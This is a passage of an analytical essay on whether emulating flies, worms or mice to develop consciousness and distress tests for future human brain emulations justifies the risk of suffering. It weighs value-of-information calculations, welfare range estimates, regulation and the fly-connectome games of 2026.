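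People who trust an emulated person's own reports would need a test mainly for damaged or early emulations that can't report anything. But these emulations are the least like a healthy human, so a reassuring test result deserves the least trust in their case.

### What an emulated mouse would add

A mouse has a cortex and a thalamus, and researchers can give mice and humans some of the same tests. One is the pulse test, which measures the complexity of the brain's response. *General Anesthesia Disrupts Complex Cortical Dynamics in Response to Intracranial Electrical Stimulation* reproduced the measure in rats and found that complexity collapsed under anaesthesia, as it does in people.

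*Cortico-thalamo-cortical interactions modulate electrically evoked EEG responses in mice* (Claar, Rembado et al., 2023) investigated why this happens. The researchers sent small electrical pulses through a wire into the cortex of mice and recorded the response with electrodes on the skull and probes inside the brain. The response was widespread and complex when the mice were awake, and much simpler under anaesthetic.

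In awake mice, a pulse deep in the cortex made nearby neurons fire briefly, go silent for about 120 milliseconds and then fire again. Neurons in the thalamus followed a similar pattern, and the team concluded that signals between the thalamus and the cortex produced the later part of the response. This later part disappeared under anaesthetic.

An emulated mouse should reproduce this sequence. If it didn't, researchers would know that something had gone wrong in a circuit that humans also have, which they couldn't learn from an emulated fly.

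Particular complexity scores are harder to carry over. Claar and colleagues stimulated the cortex directly, whereas the human test usually sends a magnetic pulse through the skull, so a mouse's score may not be comparable with a person's. Even in awake mice, the later part of the response was weaker when they were running and missing when the pulse reached only the upper layers of the cortex. Someone who stimulated an emulated person in the wrong place could wrongly conclude that the person was unconscious.

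There is also evidence that simulations may reproduce this marker too easily. Sacha, Tesler and colleagues (2025), in *A computational approach to evaluate how molecular mechanisms impact large-scale brain activity*, divided a human brain into 68 regions and modelled only the average activity in each. To simulate one type of anaesthetic, they made inhibitory signals last longer. They then stimulated one region 60 times in each condition and calculated the complexity of each response. The responses were more complex in simulated wakefulness than in simulated sleep or anaesthesia, as they are in living people.

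Hardly anyone would say that this model loses consciousness when its inhibitory signals last longer, so a drop in complexity is not good evidence that an emulation was conscious to begin with. A fixed cutoff might still exclude such crude models, but researchers would have to show that it did. They could test this on a crude model that very few people think can suffer, so they wouldn't need an animal emulation.

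The pulse test is for consciousness, so it can't show whether an experience is unpleasant. Kauvar, Richman and colleagues (2025), in *Conserved brain-wide emergence of emotional response from sensory experience*, developed a test that comes closer to measuring distress. They directed puffs of air at the eyes of humans and mice. Both blinked immediately, then kept their eyes partly closed for longer. People described the puffs as unpleasant. When given ketamine, a drug that dulls emotion, they still blinked and knew that the puffs were happening, but mostly stopped finding them unpleasant. Their prolonged eye closure also shrank. The people whose eye closure changed most also tended to report the greatest change in what they felt.

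Ketamine had the same effect on the mice's eyes. Without the drug, the longer closure built up over a series of puffs, and the mice afterwards made less effort to get rewards, which suggests that the puffs had put them in a bad state. Mice can't confirm this, and only seven of the people with electrodes in their brains met the criteria for the main analysis. Still, this test has an advantage over every fly test because people can say what they feel during the longer closure.

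Researchers could give an emulated mouse the same puffs and a simulated dose of ketamine. If the longer closure didn't shrink, they shouldn't rely on this test for an emulated human until they understood why. If it did shrink, the emulation would have reproduced a response that people associate with unpleasantness, in a brain much more like a human's than a fly's is. A faithful copy of a mouse, like one of a fly, would behave this way whether or not it felt anything.

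Shared ancestry also makes living mice a better guide to living humans. Negro and Mudrik describe an argument that if two related species share a trait, and that trait accompanies consciousness in one of them, it is simpler to suppose that it does so in both. This helps only with the left-hand column of the square, because emulated mice and emulated humans don't inherit their computer hardware from a common ancestor.

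An emulated mouse might come too late to help much. Researchers quoted by the McGovern Institute in 2026 expected a complete map of a mouse's brain to take another 10 to 15 years. If someone emulates a human in the late 2040s, as Schons guesses, researchers would have about 5 to 13 years after finishing the map to build an emulated mouse, study it and improve the tests. An emulated mouse would also be more likely to suffer than an emulated fly, for the same reasons it would be a better guide to humans.

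### The discount for uncertain transfer

The value-of-information example can show how much these doubts matter. The owners of a human emulation thought there was a 5% chance that it was sentient, and a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity was worth 1.7 units to them. Now suppose that researchers developed the test on emulated flies. With probability *t*, it is just as accurate on emulated humans. Otherwise it is no better than a coin toss. Its sensitivity and specificity on emulated humans are then both:

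**0.8*t* + 0.5(1 − *t*) = 0.5 + 0.3*t***

If *t* is 0.8, they are 74%. The calculation then goes as follows:

1. The chance that the emulation is sentient and passes is 5% × 74% = 3.7%.
2. The chance that it isn't sentient but passes is 95% × 26% = 24.7%.
3. The owners therefore protect it 28.4% of the time, which adds 2.84 to their expected loss.
4. The chance that it is sentient and fails is 5% × 26% = 1.3%, which adds another 1.3.
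5. Their expected loss is 4.14, compared with 5 without the test, so the test is worth 0.86.

A 20% chance that the test doesn't transfer has cut its value in half. In general, its value is 4.2*t* − 2.5, or zero if that is negative:

| Chance that the test transfers (*t*) | Sensitivity and specificity | Chance of sentience after a pass | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 17% | 1.7 |
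| 0.9 | 77% | 15% | 1.28 |
| 0.8 | 74% | 13% | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 71% | 11% | 0.44 |
| 0.6 | 68% | 10% | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 65% | 9% | 0 |

When *t* is below about 0.6, the chance of sentience stays under the 10% at which protection becomes worthwhile, even after a pass. The owners would leave the emulation unprotected whatever the result, so the test has no value to them.

A test might also break in a more predictable way, by failing every emulated human, perhaps because it measures something the emulation lacks. Suppose the chance of this is 20%. For owners who start at 5%, this is less harmful than the coin toss. They wouldn't have protected the emulation without the test, so a false fail changes nothing, and the test is still worth 80% of 1.7, or 1.36.

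It is much worse for owners who start at 30%, because they would protect the emulation if they had no test, and false reassurance removes that protection. If they trust the test and drop protection whenever an emulation fails it, their expected loss is 9.8 when the test works and 30 when it doesn't. The average is 0.8 × 9.8 + 0.2 × 30 = 13.8, compared with 10 if they ignore the test.

Nobody knows the value of *t* for any test. Chandaria and colleagues note that a test becomes less accurate as researchers apply it to populations less like the one they validated it on, but this doesn't give a value for *t*. *How to discover the natural kind of consciousness under population shifts* (2026) proposes a more systematic approach. Researchers would state how similar two systems are in several respects, such as their bodies, their internal organisation and how they learn, then use a statistical model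 to work out how far evidence from one system should change their beliefs about the other. The paper leaves open whether very different systems share any cluster of properties that a test could track.

On this approach, an emulated fly might count as similar to an emulated human in hardware but very different in wiring and learning. A finding about rounding errors would then change researchers' expectations about an emulated human a lot, while a finding about distress would change them only a little. People would still disagree about how similar the two emulations are, but they would have to specify which similarities they dispute.

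An emulated mouse could help by showing whether a test developed on flies works in a brain more like ours. Suppose *t* is 0.7, so the test is worth 0.44. If studying the mouse could show for certain whether the test transfers to humans, the owners would use the test only if it does. The test would then be worth 0.7 × 1.7 = 1.19, a gain of 0.75 for each human emulation. An actual study of an emulated mouse would be worth less, because a test could work on the mouse and still fail to detect an emulated person's grief.

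## When the knowledge gained would justify the risk to the animals

Even a test that might not transfer to humans could be worth developing if the flies have very little to lose. How much they have to lose depends on four things:

**expected harm = chance of sentience × intensity × duration × number of runs**

Intensity is how bad the experience would be, if there is one. The usual case for starting with flies relies on the first two factors being small. Researchers have more control over the other two, which could easily become large.

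### How much could a fly suffer?

Rethink Priorities' *Welfare Range Estimates* estimates how intense animals' experiences can be. An animal's welfare range is the gap between the best and worst experiences it can have at a given moment, compared with the same gap in humans. If the best and worst experiences are equally intense, the worst pain of an animal with a welfare range of 0.1 is a tenth as bad as a human's worst pain.

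Nobody can measure this directly. The researchers looked for over 100 traits that might go with stronger feelings, such as the ability to stop responding to something that used to bring a reward. They combined the results in several ways, ran simulations to show the uncertainty, and multiplied the results by the animal's chance of sentience. They covered 11 farmed species and not fruit flies, but Duffy estimates the fruit fly's chance of sentience in *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, a technical document for the same project.

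| Animal | Chance of sentience: median (90% range) | Chance of sentience: mean | Welfare range, human = 1: median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bee | 42% (4–91%) | 47% | 0.071 (0–0.461) |
| Fruit fly | 33% (7–92%) | 45% | No estimate |
| Black soldier fly | 22% (8–57%) | 29% | 0.013 (0–0.196) |
| Silkworm | 4% (0.2–24%) | 8% | 0.002 (0–0.073) |
| *C. elegans* | 0.4% (0–27%) | 7% | No estimate |

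The welfare ranges already include the chance that the animal feels nothing, so multiplying them by the chance of sentience would count the same doubt twice. Dividing them by that chance instead gives an estimate of how bad a black soldier fly's pain would be if it felt any. Duffy gives a mean welfare range of 0.044 in a version that also takes neuron counts into account, and dividing this by the 29% chance of sentience gives about 0.15. This rough figure suggests that if these flies feel pain, their worst pain might be around 15% as intense as a human's.

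Means are more useful than medians here because expected harm is an average, and a small chance of serious suffering can account for most of it. The worm's mean chance of sentience is 17 times its median. Someone who relied on the median would treat worms as almost certainly safe to experiment on, even though the mean is high enough that the risk deserves some thought.

The 33% estimate for the fruit fly deserves less trust than its precision suggests. Duffy started from estimates that three researchers had published in 2019, then adjusted them by comparing the fly's traits with those of unconscious processes in humans. An exponent of a quarter, a choice Duffy calls somewhat arbitrary, kept the adjustment small, so that having twice as many of the relevant traits counted as a factor of only 1.19. The adjustment raised the fly's median only from 31% to 33%, so the result mostly reflects what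 the three researchers already believed.

Black soldier flies began with the fruit fly's starting estimates but ended up at 22%. The calculation treated unknown traits as absent, so the difference between the two flies may partly reflect how much more scientists have studied fruit flies. Rethink Priorities describes the welfare ranges as placeholders, and Fischer, in *New Open Access Book*, expects them to change as people learn more about animals. The ranges are also based on the assumption that only pleasant and unpleasant experiences matter to an animal's welfare, though the researchers think dropping it would cut the figures by about two-thirds at most.

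Birch reached his view of fruit flies without such a calculation. He told 80,000 Hours that he would once have dismissed the idea that an animal so much smaller than a bee was a sentience candidate. Research on the fly's active and quiet sleep helped change his mind. So did an experiment from Michael Young's laboratory at Rockefeller University, in which flies slept badly when they could see other flies through glass but couldn't interact with them. Fruit flies also have versions of the brain structures that support learning and combine information in bees.

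None of this is direct evidence of pain, and Birch doesn't think sleep alone shows much, since worms sleep too. But the isolation experiment suggests an easy precaution. An emulated fly would be alone by default, so if it is anything like a living one, its makers should consider giving it company.

Birch classes nematode worms as an investigation priority, a weaker category than sentience candidate. This means that further research could plausibly qualify them as sentience candidates, and that people affect them in ways that might then call for precautions. Worms are in this category because nobody knows enough about what might be bad for a worm to design precautions for it, not because they have been found to feel nothing.

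### When the test breaks even

In the running example, a test with 80% sensitivity and specificity was worth 1.7 units for each human emulation that its owners thought had a 5% chance of being sentient. If people later make 1,000 such emulations, the test is worth 1,700 units in total.

Suppose developing the test takes 10,000 runs of an emulated fly, with a 5% chance that the fly feels anything. If each run does *h* units of harm to a fly that can feel, the expected harm is 10,000 × 5% × *h* = 500*h*. The test breaks even when *h* is 3.4 units, which makes the expected harm 1,700.

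To see how large a loss of 3.4 units is, suppose that the 100 units lost by leaving a sentient human emulation unprotected represent a year of the worst pain a human can feel. Suppose also that a fly's worst pain is 15% as intense. A fly feeling its worst pain constantly would then lose 15 units a year, or 3.4 units in about 83 days. The table repeats the calculation for different chances that the test transfers to humans.

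| Chance that the test transfers (*t*) | Value for 1,000 human emulations | Break-even harm per run | Equivalent time in a fly's worst pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,700 | 3.4 | 83 days |
| 0.9 | 1,280 | 2.56 | 62 days |
| 0.8 | 860 | 1.72 | 42 days |
| 0.7 | 440 | 0.88 | 21 days |
| 0.6 | 20 | 0.04 | 1 day |
| 0.5 | 0 | Never breaks even | None |

If the test has a good chance of transferring to human emulations, short experiments are easily justified. Ten thousand one-minute shocks, each as painful as anything a fly can feel, would cause about 0.014 units of expected harm, compared with hundreds or thousands of units of benefit. The minutes are presumably measured in the time the fly experiences, not the computer's running time.

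A week-long injury study is harder to justify. If a fly's worst pain is 15% as intense as a human's, a week of constant agony amounts to about 0.29 units, which is acceptable at *t* = 0.7 but not at 0.6. If it is as intense as a human's, the week amounts to 1.9 units, which is unacceptable even at 0.8. An injured fly probably wouldn't be in agony all week, so these figures likely overstate its suffering.

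When *t* is 0.5, the test is worth nothing, so no amount of gentleness helps.

The 1,700 units also include the test's whole value, even though some of it might have been gained without the flies. Suppose research on living animals and consenting people would have produced a test with 75% sensitivity and specificity anyway. That test is worth 1 unit per human emulation, so the flies add only 0.7, and the break-even harm falls from 3.4 to 1.4. The benefit shrinks again if there is a good chance that nobody ever emulates a human, or that owners ignore the results.

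A 5% chance that the emulated fly is conscious is also too high for owners who give an emulated human the same chance. Multiplying that 5% by the 33% median estimate for living flies gives the emulated fly a chance of about 1.6%, which raises the break-even harm to about 10 units.

If someone instead gives an emulated human a 50% chance of being sentient, the same reasoning gives the emulated fly a 16% chance, so experiments on it carry ten times the expected harm. The test is also worth nothing to this person. For someone who gives the emulated human a 30% chance, the test is worth just 0.2 units per human emulation, and the break-even harm is about 0.2 units per run.

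The people with the most reason to worry about emulated flies therefore have the least use for a test that might only persuade them to do what they would do anyway. The experiments seem most worthwhile to people who doubt that emulations feel anything but could still change their minds. Someone confident that emulations are sentient could still want a distress test to learn which conditions hurt them, but that knowledge would have to justify the experiments.

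This calculation assumes that benefits to human emulations can make up for harm to flies. People who think it is wrong to create a being in order to hurt it, or who give special priority to preventing suffering, will reject the calculation whatever its result.

### How cheap copying raises the stakes

A laboratory that wants 10,000 living flies has to breed, feed and house them, but once it has emulated one fly, it can run 10,000 copies for the price of the computing time.

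In the example, a copy that spends a year in constant agony suffers 15 units of harm if it can feel, or 0.75 units after allowing for the 5% chance that it can. About 2,300 such copies would cancel out the 1,700-unit benefit. If each copy is in agony only 1% of the time, it would take about 230,000. That is far more copies than a consciousness laboratory would need, but a small number for a popular game.

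This assumes that every run counts separately. Runs identical in every detail might be an exception, because if they amount to a single experience, repeating them does no extra harm. But researchers would have no reason to repeat a run exactly, since they can't learn anything from it. Useful runs differ from one another, and so would copies that thousands of people ran on their own computers.

### Fewer, gentler experiments

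In 1959, William Russell and Rex Burch proposed three principles that now guide much of animal research and also apply naturally to emulations. Replacement means using something other than an animal where possible, reduction means using fewer animals, and refinement means causing each animal less distress.

Researchers can often replace a faithful emulation with something less likely to feel. They can use the crude models they already have to check whether a marker of consciousness is too easy to meet, and they can look for software faults in an emulated worm. A fly emulation is worth using only for questions that these simpler systems can't answer.

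Reducing the number of runs would make the largest difference to the calculation. If an emulated fly passes a test about half the time, researchers can usually estimate that rate to within 10 percentage points with roughly 100 runs. Estimating it to within 1 point takes about 9,600 runs. The extra precision is nearly worthless because nobody knows whether *t* is 0.6 or 0.9. If 100 runs produced an equally useful test, the expected harm would fall by 99%, and the break-even harm would rise to 340 units per run, more than three times the loss from neglecting a sentient human emulation.

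Refinement would start with tests that need no noxious stimulus, such as those for sleep, or that use a bad taste instead of a shock. Researchers could also stop each run as soon as they had their answer, rather than leave an emulation of an injured fly running overnight.

Whether emulated flies would replace living ones is less clear. In *Trym Braathen's quick takes*, Braathen hoped that Eon's virtual fly might spare billions of laboratory flies, which would be a "huge animal welfare win", but became much less confident after reading the company's technical post. So far, models have given researchers more reasons to experiment on living flies. Shiu and colleagues, for example, had to use them to check their model's predictions. A more faithful emulation would need more recordings and checks before anyone could trust it in place of the animal.

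Once people trust a fly emulation, they may use it to spare some living flies, but also to run many experiments they would not otherwise have run. Someone who gives a faithful emulation a 5% chance of keeping the fly's sentience would expect an experiment on one living fly to do as much harm as the same experiment on 20 emulated ones. Replacing 1,000 living flies with 10,000 emulated runs would then reduce the expected harm, but replacing them with 100,000 would increase it. If that person put the chance at 50%, even the 10,000 runs would carry five times the expected harm of using the living flies.

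The law does little to encourage replacing live flies in experiments. The main UK and EU laws on animal experiments cover living vertebrates and cephalopods, such as octopuses, but not insects, so a British laboratory needs permission to injure a living mouse but not a living fly. The US Animal Welfare Act excludes all invertebrates, according to Practice Source's *Is It Time to Care About Insect Welfare?*. These laws presumably wouldn't protect an emulated mouse either, since it isn't a living animal.

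Legal protection for emulated animals could take a long time. Veit (2026), in *Breaking News*, describes an open letter from 126 academics and other professionals to the UK government. The UK recognised octopuses, crabs and lobsters as sentient in 2022 but still leaves them out of some of its main animal welfare laws. It also has no set process for deciding when new evidence about insects should lead to a review of their legal status. Emulated insects will probably wait even longer for protection than living ones.

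Because technology moves faster than policy, Birch thinks rules on artificial sentience should be stricter than today's systems alone would justify and should account for what may plausibly come next. He calls this the run-ahead principle. He also told 80,000 Hours that he would like the same review boards to consider experiments on animals and on brain tissue grown in a dish, so they can ask whether one could replace the other. These boards could also review emulations. A laboratory asking to run 10,000 emulated flies would have to say how many living flies this would spare, and the board could later check whether it had spared that many.

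### The games of September 2026

A review board can't do much about people who never apply to it. The male fruit fly connectome became public on 3 September 2026. According to Huxiu's *全球首个雄性果蝇完整神经连接图发布，数字果蝇进入游戏世界* (2026), two days later Evan Sinclair Smith, a graduate student at Georgia Tech, showed a model built from it controlling a fly in Minecraft. Other people soon had virtual flies parking cars, slicing kebabs and solving Rubik's cubes. By 26 September there were hundreds of demonstrations, including a virtual fly on the user's computer desktop (Webb, 2026, *A new prayer for the fruit fly connectome*).

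Gizmodo's *Google Mapped a Fruit Fly's Brain* (2026) describes a version of Doom by developer Alex Wormuth. Each frame of the game stimulates sensory neurons in a model of a fly's brain, and the resulting activity controls the player. When the player takes damage, the program stimulates two dopamine cells of a type that helps signal punishment in living flies. According to TechSpot, Wormuth put the code online, along with a live page where anyone could watch the training.

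This made some people uneasy. Mineault mentions a Reddit user who suggested that people were torturing the virtual fly, and replies that the models aren't conscious and nobody is tormenting them. He argues that most of the demonstrations whose code he could find lack a full loop from sensation to movement. The Beat Saber fly could play only the one song it had learned and made little use of what it saw. In other projects, the developers trained a flexible program on top of the fly's wiring, or trained the wiring itself, so the fly's own organisation hardly mattered.

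These are good reasons not to treat the game-playing as evidence of experience. They are weaker reasons to doubt that the network itself has experiences, because a system could have them without playing a game well. A better reason for doubt is that the models leave out so much. A punishment signal in such a simple network is very weak evidence of suffering.

Webb also thinks the connectome is unlikely to be sentient and doesn't want people to stop playing with it. But the lack of respect bothers Webb, because people who get used to treating a fly's brain as a toy may do the same with a cat's, or a human baby's. There is no evidence yet that this happens. If it does, the case for testing would be weaker, since finding distress only helps if people care about it.

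The episode is more worrying as a preview of what would happen to a faithful emulation. A game appeared two days after the scientific publication. Making one didn't require programming skill either, since one developer, Jessica Paquette, had an AI model write all the code for a Super Mario 64 version. A similar project requires users to supply their own copy of the game, and Webb points out the irony that Nintendo has legal rights over Mario while nobody has any on behalf of the fly.

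A laboratory can limit what its own staff do to an emulation and how many copies they run, but once it puts the files online, it can't limit what anyone else does with them or get them back. To keep control, the laboratory could leave the working emulation on its own computers and let outside researchers send in experiments. This would be compatible with Birch's demand for openness, because the laboratory could still publish the results, the number of runs and any markers of sentience.

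Such restrictions would only delay the spread of emulations. The map is already public, so others might be able to build their own emulation from a sufficiently detailed description of how to turn the map into a faithful one. And if a company is about to release an equally good emulation, one laboratory's restraint will make little difference. A laboratory should count against its project only the harm from copies that wouldn't exist without the project.

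### Testing existing flies and making new ones

These figures support the weak claim that researchers should test animal emulations that others are making anyway. If a company has already run an emulated fly for a month, searching the saved activity for signs of distress causes no further harm, so almost any benefit justifies it.

The results could also help the flies themselves. If a company runs 100,000 copies and researchers find that a fault keeps their damage signals switched on, the company can fix it. That benefit doesn't depend on whether anyone emulates a human or whether the test would transfer to a human emulation.

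Noxious tests on existing emulations need more justification, because they add a shock or injury that the fly wouldn't otherwise receive. The fact that the fly already exists isn't enough to justify them. They are reasonable if researchers can't answer the question from recorded activity, the runs are few and short, and some possible result would change how the company treats its flies or how people treat later emulations.

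The strong claim, that researchers should create animal emulations in order to test them, holds only under stricter conditions:

1. Human emulation is likely enough that people will probably need the test.
2. Researchers can name a result that would change how someone treats a human emulation, and that person would act on it.
3. The finding is likely to transfer. In the running example, this means *t* has to be above about 0.6, and comfortably above it if the experiments are long.
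4. Living animals, consenting people and cruder models can't provide the same knowledge with less risk.
5. The laboratory can keep the number of runs small and prevent others from copying the emulation.

The third and fourth conditions are hard to meet together. Researchers can use crude models or emulated worms to get most of the findings that would transfer best to a human emulation. A faithful fly emulation is most useful for learning what distress looks like in an emulation, but that knowledge is much less likely to transfer.

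It is fairly easy to accept that the knowledge gained from emulating worms would justify the risk, which is low, though not zero. A worm emulation could reveal software faults that would also affect a human one. Emulating flies could become reasonable once researchers have learned all they can from cruder models and still have a specific question, such as whether a test that works in living flies stops working when every neuron is digital. A hundred short runs on a computer that the laboratory controls might then be enough to answer it.

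With an emulated mouse, both *t* and the risk of suffering would be higher. Someone who thinks there is a 50% chance that the emulation keeps the mouse's sentience should treat a painful experiment on two emulated mice about as seriously as the same experiment on one living mouse. A laboratory that couldn't justify the experiment on a living mouse shouldn't build two emulated mice to run it on.
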